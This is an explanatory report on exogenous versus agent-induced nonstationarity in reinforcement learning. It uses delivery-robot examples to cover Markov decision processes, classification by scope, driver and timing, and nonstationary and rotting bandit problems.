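# Exogenous and agent-induced nonstationarity in reinforcement learning

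## What it means for an agent's environment to change

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Engineers apply it to robots, traffic signals, health apps and recommender systems. Most methods assume that the rules of the program's environment stay fixed, which is doubtful in many of these applications. Roads ice over, motors wear out faster under hard driving, and a recommender's users may come to like different things partly because of what it recommended. Researchers call an environment nonstationary when its rules change over time. The change is exogenous if it would have happened whatever the program did, and agent-induced if it depends on the program's behaviour.

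### The decision problem

For a robot that delivers parcels in a town, the *agent* is the control program and the *environment* is everything the program interacts with, including the streets and the customers. The robot's own wheels and battery also belong to the environment, because the program cannot alter them at will. At each step the agent receives a *state*, which might consist of the robot's position, its battery charge and the parcels still on board, and picks an *action*, such as turning left or going back to charge. The environment then returns a *reward*, a number that rates what just happened (perhaps 1 for a delivered parcel and −3 for a flat battery), and moves to a new state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, which gives each available action a probability in each state.

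What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the total reward over time. Some work falls into separate runs that start afresh, like a working day that begins at the depot with a full battery. Each such run is an *episode*, and the return can be a plain sum. Where the work never ends, a plain sum may grow without limit, so the usual definition shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

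Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later than another counts for about 35% as much.

The standard mathematical model of an agent interacting with its environment is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a list ⟨S, A, p, r, γ⟩, where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and γ is the discount factor. The transition function p(s′|s, a), also called the environment's *dynamics*, gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The reward function r(s, a) gives the expected reward for taking that action.

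"Markov" means that once the agent has the current state and action, earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next. If the robot's state left out battery charge, it would break this condition, because the distance driven since the last charge would then help predict a breakdown. Treating the whole history as the state always satisfies the condition, as Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, though such a state is often too large to work with.

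### Stationarity in two senses

In reinforcement learning, an environment is stationary when p and r are the same functions at every time. Each policy π then has a single expected return J(π) over episodes that start the same way, regardless of when they take place. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with the usage in time-series statistics, where a series is stationary if the distribution of any finite stretch stays the same when the stretch is shifted in time. The reinforcement learning definition applies to the rules that generate the data rather than to the data themselves.

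The robot's data can be nonstationary even when the dynamics of its environment have not changed. Its battery readings fall all day between charges, so a statistician would not call the series stationary, but driving still drains the battery in the same way. The dynamics can also change without affecting the data. If the town closes a bridge that the robot never crosses, the robot's logs look exactly as they did before. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) studies hidden changes of this kind, which leave the distribution of trajectories under the deployed policy the same, so only deliberate test actions can expose them.

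Assuming stationarity is sometimes sensible. Gazi and colleagues give the example of the agent that beat champion human drivers in the racing simulator Gran Turismo. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation and then deployed it as a fixed controller. Opponents varied from race to race, but the physics and the goal hardly changed. The assumption seldom suits systems that deal with people. In *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) name traffic signal control, robotics and mobile health as areas where it is likely to fail, and they offer a statistical test that needs only historical data. They test whether the *optimal policy* has changed over time, which is narrower than whether anything has changed. For example, if bad weather slows every road in the town by the same proportion, the fastest route stays the same even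 though every trip takes longer.

### Ice, worn wheels and other robots

Suppose the robot can reach a customer by a hill road in 10 minutes or by a flat road in 14, and its reward is the negative of the travel time. Under fixed rules, it should take the hill road every time.

When winter comes, the hill road ices over and takes 20 minutes on average, while the flat road still takes 14. The robot did not cause the ice and cannot remove it, so it does well enough by *tracking*, which means adapting to the environment as it currently is. It needs to notice the change, switch to the flat road, and try the hill road occasionally to check whether the ice has gone.

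When an environment changes, it is hard to decide what an agent should do with old experience. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that adapt by reading a record of past interactions, without updating their internal parameters. It defines nonstationarity as change that alters which past evidence remains valid for action. For example, delivery times recorded in December mislead an agent in July but become useful again the next December, so an agent that discards all its old experience has to relearn winter conditions every year.

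The agent should respond differently to wear. Suppose there is no ice, but each trip over the hill wears the wheels enough to make every later delivery 0.1 minutes slower on either road. The hill is still 4 minutes faster on any given day, so an agent that only tracks current delivery times will take it every day while deliveries get slower on both roads. An agent that accounts for the wear it causes should mostly take the flat road, because a hill trip saves 4 minutes now but adds 0.1 minutes to each later delivery. The trip reduces total delivery time only if fewer than 40 deliveries remain after it. The logs may not make the cause obvious, since slowly lengthening times on both roads look much like ordinary ageing unless someone compares weeks of hill driving with weeks of flat driving.

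In the last variation the wheels are sound, but other delivery robots use the flat road, and our robot spends 5 of the trip's 14 minutes queueing behind them. These robots also learn, and after enough encounters they move to other streets to avoid ours. If our robot keeps to the flat road for a few weeks, the queue disappears and the trip drops to 9 minutes, which is faster than the hill route. An agent that compares today's times will probably never discover this, because the flat road is slower every day until the other robots have left.

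Wheels have no goals, whereas the other robots pursue rewards of their own. They may come back if our robot changes its habits, and some of their behaviour would have changed anyway as they got better at their jobs, so this is a case of *mixed* change. The right response depends on how they learn. Khetarpal and colleagues give the formal reason. From one agent's side, the dynamics are an average over what everyone else does. Writing b for the actions of the others and π(b|s) for their joint policy,

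p(s′|s, a) = Σ_b π(b|s) p(s′|s, a, b).

While the other agents keep their policies fixed, the average over their actions is also fixed, so the single agent faces an ordinary stationary problem. When the others start to learn, π(b|s) changes, and so do the dynamics the agent faces.

### Ordinary state change and hidden state

An environment's state can vary over time while its rules stay constant. The battery runs down, parcels leave the van, and evening comes. An MDP is designed to describe these changes of state, and they do not count as changes to the environment in the sense meant here.

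Whether an environment counts as changing depends on what the state includes. Khetarpal and colleagues describe a taxi agent that faces different traffic and demand during the morning rush, lunchtime and the evening rush. If the agent's state omits the time of day, the same turn has different consequences at different hours, and the dynamics seem to shift several times a day. If the state includes the time, a single transition function can describe the whole day, provided that traffic and demand follow much the same pattern each day. The same goes for the delivery robot's wheels. If the state includes tread depth, wear is just another state change, and a method that maximises long-run return will account for its effect on later rewards.

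But the robot may have no sensor for tread depth. An environment is *partially observable* when the agent receives only incomplete or noisy information about the true state. The formal model, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), adds to the MDP a function x(o|s) that gives the probability of observation o in state s. The agent has to form a belief about the state from its history. Gazi and colleagues note that data from such an environment will appear nonstationary even if the underlying dynamics never change.

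Khetarpal and colleagues show that an MDP whose dynamics p(s′|s, a, t) depend on the time t is equivalent to a process with a larger state ŝ = [s, t], of which the agent observes only s. The dynamics p(ŝ′|ŝ, a) of this larger process don't change over time. Including time in the hidden state is enough to model ice that comes and goes on fixed dates. Wear also depends on what a robot has done, so two robots of the same age can have very different wheels. To model it, the hidden state has to include whatever the agent's actions alter.

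Nonstationarity is in a way just a matter of how the problem is described, and Khetarpal and colleagues treat the two descriptions as complementary views of one problem. But adding a clock to the state adds no information to learn from. If the clock counts up forever, the agent never visits the same full state twice and cannot learn by averaging over visits. Standard methods for tasks that never end assume that the agent can always return to any state. Chandak and colleagues use health care to show how badly this assumption can fail, because public health has a single history and nobody can revisit a past year to sample it again. If the rules can change in any way at all, there is no consistent signal to learn from under either description. Learning requires a further assumption about the change, such as a limit on how fast it happens.

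### Data that shift while the environment stays fixed

A learner's data also change because the learner itself changes. Early in training, a robot that picks turns nearly at random sees little beyond the streets around the depot. As its policy improves, it travels farther and its logs fill up with places it had never reached, even though the town has not changed.

*Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Igl, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) lists three such effects. First, the agent visits different states as its policy changes. Second, the values of those states change, since the expected return from a street corner depends on how well the agent drives from there. Third, the training targets change. Many algorithms estimate a state's value partly from their own current estimate for the next state, so the target shifts as the estimates improve, even under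 a fixed policy. Chandak and colleagues class such moving targets as artefacts of the learning algorithm.

Artefacts can still do damage. Igl and colleagues first looked for this damage outside reinforcement learning, in an image classification task where they could control the data exactly. They trained a network for 2,500 passes and altered the data during the first 1,000. In one version, they started with a small part of the dataset and gradually added the rest. In others, they started with wrong labels and gradually corrected them. The remaining 1,500 passes used clean, complete data. Accuracy on the training images was almost unaffected, but accuracy on unseen images was markedly lower, even after the 1,500 clean passes.

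That is evidence by analogy, but the remedy they derived from it also helped reinforcement learning agents. They periodically trained a newly initialised network to imitate the current one and then continued with the copy, and the agents did better on game levels not used in training. This method would not help a robot trained in summer to handle an icy hill, because the new network would only copy the policy learned in summer.

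The same distinction determines how the data can be used. *Where to Intervene* (2025) presents a method for finding which of an agent's many possible actions matter, and treats the data collected between two policy updates as stationary. If only the policy changes, the method can run on each batch separately. If the dynamics or rewards change, it must also detect the change points, split the data there, and assume that the environment was stationary between them.

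One rough check for change is to freeze the policy. In a stationary environment, the average return over comparable episodes then stays level apart from noise, so a steady drift suggests that the environment is changing. The check does not reveal whether the agent is causing the change, because wheels keep wearing under a frozen policy just as ice keeps forming. The environment can also change while the return stays level, as in the closed bridge example.

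### Regret and off-policy evaluation

*Regret* over T steps is the expected total reward of a stated comparison strategy minus the expected total reward of the learner. In a changing environment, it depends heavily on which comparison is chosen. Suppose half the year is icy. The best single road for the whole year is then the flat one, at 14 minutes per delivery, because the hill averages 15. Switching with the seasons averages 12. A robot that averages 13 minutes is a minute per delivery faster than the best fixed choice and a minute slower than the best switching strategy. If the robot's choices also wear its wheels, the comparison strategy would have left them in a different condition, so a fair comparison has to count that strategy's reward in the environment it would itself have produced. In real deployments, regret is mostly a theoretical measure because, as Gazi and colleagues observe,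 computing it requires knowing the optimal value function.

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how one policy would perform from data that another policy gathered. For example, an operator might have logs from a robot that mostly took the hill and want to know how a robot that always takes the flat road would do. The usual methods give more weight to logged actions that the new policy would favour, and they assume a stationary environment. Chandak and colleagues warn that without this assumption, an informative forecast may be impossible unless the change has some structure, even when the change is purely exogenous. Agent-induced change adds another problem, because the logging policy may have caused the trends in its own data. In the robot's logs, flat-road deliveries get slower each month because of the hill trips, so the same slowdown might not occur under a policy that always takes the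 flat road.

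## Classifying change by scope, driver and timing

Ice on the road and wear on the wheels can produce the same rise in a delivery robot's trip times, but the robot should respond to them differently. Knowing only that an environment is nonstationary is therefore not enough to choose a method. Khetarpal and colleagues classify changing environments by *scope* (which parts of the problem change) and *driver* (what causes the change). They treat *timing* as a further assumption about the form of the change, but it affects the choice of method enough to count as a third axis.

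### Scope

The most general problem in their scheme is a list of six components, each of which may depend on the time t:

⟨S(t), A(t), r(t), p(t), x(t), O(t)⟩

S, A, r and p are the state set, action set, reward function and transition function of an MDP, x is the observation function, and O is the set of possible observations. The scope α is the set of components in {S, A, r, p, x, O} that differ between at least two times. For the delivery robot, α includes r if a new penalty is added for late parcels, p if ice forms on the hill, x if the camera lens gets scratched, and A if the town bans robots from making U-turns.

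Most research keeps α small. Researchers commonly let the rewards, the dynamics or both vary, and less often the actions or observations. Khetarpal and colleagues knew of no method that let every component vary, and they left open how much an agent could still learn in that case.

The scope of a change determines which knowledge stays useful. If only the penalty for a late parcel changes, a delivery robot can use the travel times it has already learned to plan new routes. If ice changes the travel times, the robot has to relearn them, but it still knows the penalty.

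### Driver

Khetarpal and colleagues give the driver four possible values: stationary, passive, active and hybrid. Passive, active and hybrid correspond to exogenous, agent-induced and mixed change. The definitions use f(i, t) for the value of any component at time t, given an input i such as a state and an action:

- Stationary: the expected value of f(i, t) is the same at all times, for every input.
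- Passive: where the expected value differs between times t and t′, the size of the difference is independent of a, for every action a.
- Active: where it differs, the size of the difference depends on a, for every action a.
- Hybrid: the size of the difference is independent of a for some actions, times and inputs, and depends on a for others.

The agent's task can vary even when the driver is stationary. In multi-task learning, for example, a robot might be assigned a different district each morning. Khetarpal and colleagues count the driver as stationary if each day's district comes from one fixed distribution that the robot cannot influence.

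The verbal definitions are a better guide than the formulas. In the formulas, the action a has no time index, so it could be the action at time t, any action between t and t′, or every action the agent has ever taken. For wheel wear, every earlier hill trip matters. The phrase "for every action" is also a problem. If hill trips wear the wheels and flat trips do not, the change depends on only some actions, and a literal reader would have to call it hybrid even though no outside process is involved. In their discussion, Khetarpal and colleagues reserve that label for settings where outside causes also contribute.

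They report that the clear majority of experiments on continual reinforcement learning assume passive change, although they think hybrid change best represents many real applications. Their active category includes both side effects such as wear and agents that deliberately generate their own goals, practice environments or opponents to learn faster.

### A definition that includes the agent's history

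Chandak and colleagues give a cleaner definition. They describe the agent's life as a sequence of environments M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, one for each episode. These environments share the same states, actions and observations, but each has its own dynamics, reward function, observation function and distribution of starting states. Hᵢ is the record of what the agent observed, did and received as reward in episode i. A transition function then gives the probability of each possible next environment:

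T(m, h, m′) = Pr(Mᵢ₊₁ = m′ | Mᵢ = m, Hᵢ = h)

Change is exogenous if T(m, h, m′) has the same value for every history h. This removes the doubt about which action matters, because h contains all the actions of the episode.

Suppose an episode is one day and the robot's wheels are either sound or worn. If sound wheels have a 2% chance of being worn by the next day whichever road the robot takes, the change is exogenous. If the chance is 10% after a day on the hill and zero after a day on the flat road, the change is agent-induced. If it is 10% after the hill and 2% after the flat road, and the 2% comes from rubber ageing that would happen even if the robot stayed in the garage, the change is mixed.

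T has to describe what causes the environment to change, not just what predicts it. The robot's record might include photographs of dark clouds, taken on days that often precede icy ones. The history then helps to forecast the next environment, but the robot did not make the ice. Change is agent-induced if different actions on the same day would have altered the probabilities for the next day's environment.

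The definition covers only change between episodes, and it lets the next environment depend only on the latest environment and episode. Chandak and colleagues adopt the second restriction for simplicity and note that their results extend to cases where the next environment also depends on earlier episodes.

### Actions, policies and other agents

In T(m, h, m′), the agent affects its environment through what it did. This works for a robot's wheels, because a hill trip wears them equally whether the robot planned it or chose it at random. People, however, can respond to the policy itself. If a bus company announces that it will fine every passenger without a ticket, passengers may all buy tickets before an inspector issues a single fine, and the company's records will then contain no fines. A policy of never fining anyone would leave the same records until those passengers learned of it. To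 cover this case, the transition function needs the policy as another input, T(m, h, π, m′), much as models of performative prediction make the environment a function of the deployed policy. If outsiders cannot read the policy, they have to infer it from the agent's actions, so the history is enough again, though it may have to be long.

Responses by other agents also differ from physical effects. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) defines *endogenous nonstationarity* as change in the dynamics or the reward measure that occurs because other agents adapt to a deployed policy π. The paper writes the new dynamics as P_π(s′|s, a) and notes that the physical laws may stay constant throughout.

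They divide these adaptations into three channels. Individuals change their behaviour, as when students reorganise their studying around an AI tutor. Institutions change their practices, as when recruiters and personnel departments revise how they work after a firm introduces automated screening. Other algorithms retrain, as when competing pricing programs learn from one another's prices.

This definition excludes worn wheels, so it does not cover all agent-induced change. The restriction suits a position paper about AI systems among people and other programs, but readers who take "endogenous" to mean everything the agent causes will misread the paper. The boundary is also a little unclear. Trivedi and colleagues describe all three channels as classes of best-responding agents, which do what is best for themselves given what the system does. But one of their examples is pilots who lose flying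 skill because they rely on the autopilot, and the pilots do not really choose that loss as a best response.

The distinction still has practical value. An engineer can measure wear on a test bench and expect other wheels of the same type to wear similarly. Measurements of how customers or competitors respond are less reliable, because their responses depend on what they want and know, and both can change.

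### Timing

Researchers make learning possible by assuming one of several limits on change. A common one is *Lipschitz continuity*, which limits the speed of change. Khetarpal and colleagues state it with a constant C that holds for every input and every pair of times:

|f(i, t) − f(i, t′)| ≤ C |t − t′|

If expected delivery times satisfy this condition with C = 0.1 minutes per day, an estimate that was accurate ten days ago is off by at most 1 minute today, so C can be used to set how much weight the learner gives old data.

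Under *piecewise* change, the environment stays fixed between change points and may jump by any amount at each one, as when the town closes a bridge. The learner's task is then to find the latest change point and set aside the data from before it. Khetarpal and colleagues observe that most methods for slow or piecewise change only react to changes, because the methods' designers consider the process that produces them too hard to learn.

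A *variation budget* limits the total amount of change over T steps and leaves its distribution open. Run and Ding give one version, where P is the dynamics, R is the reward function and ‖·‖∞ picks out the largest difference:

B_T = Σₜ₌₂ᵀ (‖Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁‖∞ + ‖Rₜ − Rₜ₋₁‖∞)

If we measure delivery times alone, a rise of 0.1 minutes a day for 60 days uses 6 minutes of budget, the same as a single overnight jump of 6 minutes, so the budget does not distinguish gradual change from abrupt change. It also ignores predictability. The delivery time over the icy hill rises from 10 minutes to 20 and falls back every year, which uses 20 minutes of budget each time, although a robot that knows the date could predict nearly all of the change.

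When change is *periodic*, an agent benefits from remembering what it learned in earlier periods. Khetarpal and colleagues use the example of their taxi agent, which faces rush hours every day. If the agent improves its policy only for the current period, it takes many learning steps in a row on morning traffic and may lose what it knew about evenings, an effect known as *catastrophic forgetting*. An agent that recognises that each period will make up a constant share of its future can balance its updates. Run and Ding separate periodic change from regimes that return on no fixed schedule, where the agent also has to recognise which old regime has come back. Their list of patterns also includes the arrival of tasks or observations absent from early experience, and changes that an adversary times to do the most harm.

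Change can occur between episodes or within one. If the environment changes only between episodes, the agent can use data from earlier in an episode to make later decisions in it. Liotet (2023), in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that if the dynamics can shift at any decision, it becomes less clear what counts as a single task, and the agent has to analyse past data more carefully.

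Some outside events are brief but have lasting effects. Ayyagari and Dukkipati (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes under External Temporal Processes*, give the examples of an interest rate cut, which might affect share prices for months, and a flash crash, whose effect might be over in hours. In their model, the dynamics depend on the whole history of outside events, but each event's influence shrinks over time. The dynamics keep changing after an event has ended, so neither a piecewise model nor a record of today's events alone describes them well.

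Agent-induced change also has a *response lag*, the time between the agent's behaviour and its effect on the environment. A robot's wheels wear during the trip itself, but people and institutions take longer to respond. Trivedi and colleagues note that developers can update an AI system in days, whereas new skills, routines, laws and social norms take weeks, months or years to develop. If the other delivery robots need three weeks to abandon the flat road, an operator who keeps our robot there for a two-week trial will see only the queue. A lag can also make agent-induced change look exogenous. Suppose the operator sends our robot back to the hill after the trial, and the other robots respond to the trial by leaving the flat road a week later. The logs will show the queue disappearing while our robot was somewhere else.

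With lags this long, T has to be defined carefully, with the other robots' growing reluctance to queue included in m. Otherwise the latest episode may appear to have no effect, and a delayed response to the agent would be mistaken for exogenous change.

### Two classifications from 2026

Run and Ding also classify settings on three axes: the component that changes, the temporal pattern of the change, and the evidence from which the agent can notice it. None of these axes covers what drives the change. The evidence may be an explicit announcement or clues in the rewards and transitions, and it may also be noisy, late or compatible with several explanations. Run and Ding combine the axes in labels such as "reward/abrupt/partial", for an unannounced switch of rewards.

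Their list of components goes beyond the six in Khetarpal and colleagues' scheme. It includes changes in what an action means, such as when a software update assigns a familiar command to a different function, and changes in who collected the data, which make old demonstrations less trustworthy even if the environment has not changed.

The evidence axis is useful because two agents that face the same change may have very different chances of noticing it. Late evidence means the agent has yet to find out about a change that has already happened, whereas a response lag is a delay before the environment itself changes.

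These labels omit the cause of the change. Wheels that slowly harden with age and wheels that slowly wear down from driving on hills would both be labeled "dynamics/gradual/partial". Omitting the cause is reasonable for Run and Ding's question, which is whether an agent can tell what past evidence still holds. But a robot with perfectly current evidence could still wear out its wheels by driving on hills.

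Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, arguing that many deployed agents should never stop learning, list four sources of nonstationarity after deployment:

- Action-induced nonstationarity, as when a recommender's repeated suggestions change what its users like.
- Changes in environment dynamics from outside causes, such as seasons, ageing hardware and new regulations.
- Evolving goals, as when an operator's priorities shift and the reward function shifts with them.
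- Emergent novelty, meaning situations that training did not cover, including rare disasters that the agent wrongly treats as impossible.

This list works as a checklist for engineers, but its entries classify change by different criteria. Action-induced and outside change differ in driver. Evolving goals are defined by scope, since they concern the reward function, and either driver can cause them. An operator might raise the penalty for late parcels because a competitor did, or because its own robot had been late too often.

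Emergent novelty can occur without any change in the environment, as when a robot comes across new streets while exploring an unchanged town. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) similarly lists an agent's own exploration among the reasons its observations shift, along with its actions and those of other agents.

Behdin and colleagues also use a broad notion of action-induced change. Their formal model defines the environment as a function of the entire history, so each new history in effect produces a new environment for the future. But a robot that drives north will see northern streets next even if the town's rules are fixed, and this report calls that an ordinary change of state.

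### The objection from a larger state

A sceptic can object that this classification depends on a poor choice of state. If adding time or the hidden causes to the state always removes nonstationarity, asking what drives it may seem pointless.

Chandak and colleagues accept that their sequence of environments is equivalent to one very long episode in a single large, partially observable environment. They keep the sequence because it divides the agent's only history into pieces that can be compared, provided that the way one piece leads to the next stays fixed. But Khetarpal and colleagues point out that with the single-environment description, an agent can become steadily more certain about how the whole system behaves, whereas assuming slow or piecewise change gives it only a local view.

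But the conclusion does not follow, because the question of the driver reappears inside the larger state. Let z be the added variable, such as the amount of ice or the depth of the tread. Khetarpal and colleagues write its transitions as follows:

- Exogenous: p(z′ | z)
- Agent-induced: p(z′ | s, a, z)

Both functions can stay fixed forever, so both descriptions are stationary. They differ in whether the agent can influence z. That influence can come through the state s as well as the action a. If cobbles wear the wheels however the robot drives on them, the current action doesn't affect the wear, but earlier actions brought the robot to the cobbles.

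When planning a route, the robot should forecast the ice but need not count it among the route's consequences, because the ice changes the same way under every policy. Tread depth depends on the policy, so a fair comparison of routes has to include how each one changes it.

Designers can also add the wrong variable to the state. Suppose the robot has made one hill trip a day, each of which slows all later deliveries by 0.1 minutes, and its designers respond to the trend by adding a clock. A model fitted to those data will predict that deliveries will be 10 minutes slower after another 100 days, whichever road the robot takes. But if the robot took only the flat road during that time, its deliveries would not slow any further. The model fits the past data but gets this prediction wrong because it attributes the wear to elapsed time instead of hill trips.

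When events are exogenous, adding them to the state can be manageable. Ayyagari and Dukkipati add the full list of past outside events, which restores an ordinary Markov decision process, though one with an infinitely long state. The events remain exogenous because neither the state nor the actions affect them. Ayyagari and Dukkipati prove that a policy can ignore events more than T steps old and still come within any chosen distance ε of the best possible return, if T is large enough. Let M_t bound the influence of an event t steps old on the dynamics, and N_t its influence on later events. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, T is large enough when the sums of M_t and N_t over all t > T are each less than ε(1 − γ)²/4.

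When γ is 0.9, the return is at most 10. To guarantee a return within 1 of the best, each sum must be below 0.0025. If the bounds start at one half and halve with every step, nine steps of history are enough. If they start at one half but halve only every ten steps, shrinking at a steady rate, 116 steps are needed.

Other learning agents make the added variable much larger, because it has to include their current policies and update rules, and our agent usually observes neither. By the same test, our agent influences the added variable if the other agents' updates depend on what it does, even when most of their learning is beyond its control.

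### Delayed actions

Whether an environment appears nonstationary can depend on the choice of state, as it does when actions are delayed. Suppose each steering command takes effect five steps after the robot issues it. If the program sees only the robot's current position, the same command in the same place can lead to different results at different times, because the robot is still carrying out a command from five steps earlier. The environment's rules therefore seem to change, and the changes depend on the robot's own past actions.

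Liotet classes the effect of a delay as active nonstationarity for an agent that ignores its pending commands. The change arises within episodes and is smooth, because the list of pending commands changes by only one entry at each step. The streets and the motors stay the same. Once the designers add the five pending commands to the state, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, and the apparent agent-induced change disappears.

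Adding tread depth to the state would remove the nonstationarity caused by wheel wear, just as adding the list of recent commands does for delay. Actions influence the added variable in both cases. But the robot already knows which commands it has sent, so it needs no new sensor to track them. Each command also drops off the list after five steps, while a hill trip wears the wheels permanently. The robot can therefore handle delay by keeping track of its recent commands, but the remedy for wear is partly to drive differently.

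Keeping a list of pending commands greatly increases the number of states the agent must handle. With four possible commands and a delay of five steps, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible lists for every position of the robot. Some designers therefore leave the list out. Liotet cites an earlier result that in some delayed problems, an agent without the list can do better by varying its policy over time than by following any fixed policy.

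### Six everyday examples

The table below classifies six situations, assuming the agent's state leaves out whatever is changing. The agents are, in order, a delivery robot, a home thermostat that minimises heating bills, a self-driving car, a robot vacuum, a navigation app and a chess program that plays the same person every week.

| Example | Scope | Driver | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice covers a hill road every winter | Dynamics | Exogenous | Periodic |
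| The electricity company raises its night tariff | Rewards | Exogenous | Piecewise, with one jump on a known date |
| Hard braking thins the car's brake pads | Dynamics | Agent-induced, by a physical effect | Smooth, with almost no lag |
| Dust builds up on the vacuum cleaner's camera | Observation function | Mixed: dust settles anyway, and cleaning stirs up more | Smooth, with a jump whenever the owner wipes the lens |
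| The council closes a side street after the app fills it with traffic | Available actions | Agent-induced, through a response by other people | Piecewise, after a lag of months |
| The chess partner improves and learns the program's favourite openings | Dynamics | Mixed: general practice helps, and so does studying this opponent | Smooth from game to game, with a lag of several games |

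## Bandit problems: options that decay on their own and options that decay with use

The cause of a change matters even in the *multi-armed bandit*, the simplest problem in reinforcement learning. A gambler faces K slot machines, or *arms*, and pulls one per round for T rounds. Each pull pays a random reward whose average the gambler doesn't know. There are no states to plan through, and the difficulty is in dividing the pulls between trying arms to learn their values (*exploration*) and pulling the arm that looks best so far (*exploitation*). In *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) trace the problem to drug testing in the 1930s and mention later uses including pricing, packet routing and online advertising.

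In the classical bandit problem, each arm's average reward stays constant. *Rested* arms, which go back to Gittins and Jones (1974) and Gittins (1979), change value only when the agent pulls them, so the change is agent-induced. For a recommender, a song that bores a listener a little more with each play is a rested arm. *Restless* arms, which Whittle introduced in 1988, change whether or not the agent pulls them, so the change is exogenous, as when a news article goes stale.

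### Eight rounds with two arms

Suppose a gambler plays eight rounds with two arms whose rewards have no noise. Arm B's reward is always 0.65, while arm A's starts at 1.0 and falls in steps of 0.1. If A is rested, its reward falls after each pull of A. If A is restless, its reward falls after every round, whichever arm the gambler pulls.

| Order of pulls | A decays with use | A decays with time |
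|---|---|---|
| A four times, then B four times | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| B four times, then A four times | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| A every time, or B every time | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Four early pulls of A bring 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 3.4, and four pulls of B bring 2.6. If A decays only with use, it still brings 3.4 when the gambler pulls B first. If A decays with time, it has dropped to 0.6 by round five, and its four pulls bring only 1.8. The gambler therefore has to use a restless arm while it is good, but can leave a rested arm for later without losing reward.

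A gambler who starts with A sees the same rewards in both versions, so they can't tell from the rewards why A is getting worse. They could find out by leaving A alone for a while and then pulling it again. After two pulls of A and two of B, the next pull of A pays 0.8 if the decay comes from use and 0.6 if it comes from time. With noisy rewards, the gambler would need many such comparisons.

### Drift within a variation budget

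Besbes and colleagues studied arms that drift on their own within a variation budget V_T. Each round uses up as much of the budget as the largest change in any arm's average reward. They measure regret against a *dynamic oracle*, which pulls the best arm of the moment in every round and would earn 6.0 in the eight-round example. They prove that the lowest regret any learner can guarantee is of the order

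(K·V_T)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

up to a factor that depends on the logarithm of K. With arms that never change, regret can be as low as order √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is the difference between 1,000 and 10,000. If the budget grows in proportion to T, so does the regret, and the learner never catches up with the oracle.

To prove that no learner can do better, Besbes and colleagues divide the T rounds into batches of Δ rounds. In each batch, one randomly chosen arm has an average reward of ½ + ε and the others have an average reward of ½. If ε is about 1/√Δ, a batch is too short for the learner to identify the better arm reliably, so it loses about Δ × ε = √Δ per batch. Over T/Δ batches, the total loss is about T/√Δ. Shorter batches increase this loss, but every change of the best arm uses up ε of the budget. The shortest batch that a fixed budget allows lasts about T^(2/3)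 rounds, which makes the total loss about T^(2/3).

Their own method restarts a standard algorithm called Exp3 from scratch after a set number of rounds. Exp3 gives more probability to arms that have given high rewards but keeps trying the others. With two arms, 5,000 rounds and a budget of 3, their formula gives a restart about every 157 rounds. Longer intervals would leave the learner with stale data, and shorter ones with too little data to average out the noise. In simulations with that budget, regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the predicted power of two thirds.

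*Upper confidence bound* (UCB) methods pull the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, which is its average reward so far plus a margin that shrinks as the learner pulls the arm more often. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) showed that these methods also reach the best possible order of regret under a variation budget if they restart periodically, keep only a sliding window of recent rounds, or discount older rewards. All three are forms of tracking, which is enough here because pulling an arm doesn't affect any arm's later rewards.

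### Why forgetting fails when decay comes from use

*Rotting Bandits* (Levine, Crammer and Mannor, 2017) studies rested arms whose average reward can only fall. Its examples include advertisements that lose their effect on people who have seen them often, and crowdsourcing workers who get bored with a task.

Each arm's reward depends only on how many times that arm has been pulled, and it never increases with use. The total reward therefore depends only on how many times the gambler pulls each arm. A gambler who knew every arm's future rewards could collect the T largest rewards overall by always pulling the arm with the largest next reward. Levine and colleagues prove that this greedy policy is optimal, so the difficulty lies entirely in estimating each arm's next reward from noisy data.

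They tested this in a simulation of 30,000 rounds with two arms. One arm's average reward was always 0.5. The other's was 1.0 for its first 7,500 pulls and 0.4 after that. They compared their own method, which averages the rewards from each arm's most recent pulls, with ordinary UCB, discounted UCB and sliding-window UCB. Their method had the lowest regret in all 100 runs. In two further set-ups with ten gradually decaying arms, it beat each of the other methods in at least 97 of 100 runs. They had searched for good discount factors and window lengths for the other methods, so bad settings are unlikely to explain the results. They tested only three simulated set-ups, though, and did not prove that the other methods must fail.

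The likely reason is that the rivals discard data according to how many rounds have passed. The search chose a window of 4,000 rounds for sliding-window UCB in the two-arm test. Once the second arm drops to 0.4, the learner should never pull it again. But after 4,000 rounds without a pull, the window holds no data on that arm, and the learner has to try it again. That would be sensible with a restless arm, which might have recovered, but a rested arm hasn't changed since its last pull, so every new trial is wasted. The method of Levine and colleagues counts back over pulls instead of rounds, so its data on an unused arm never expire.

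Their regret bound grows as K^(1/3)·T^(2/3). In *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones*, Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues (2018) lowered this to order √(KT), up to a logarithmic factor, which is about the same as for arms that never change. Decay from use is therefore easier to handle than drift, although the earlier bound had suggested it might be as hard. Their algorithm compares arms first on their latest reward, then on averages over longer and longer runs of recent pulls, and drops any arm that falls clearly behind.

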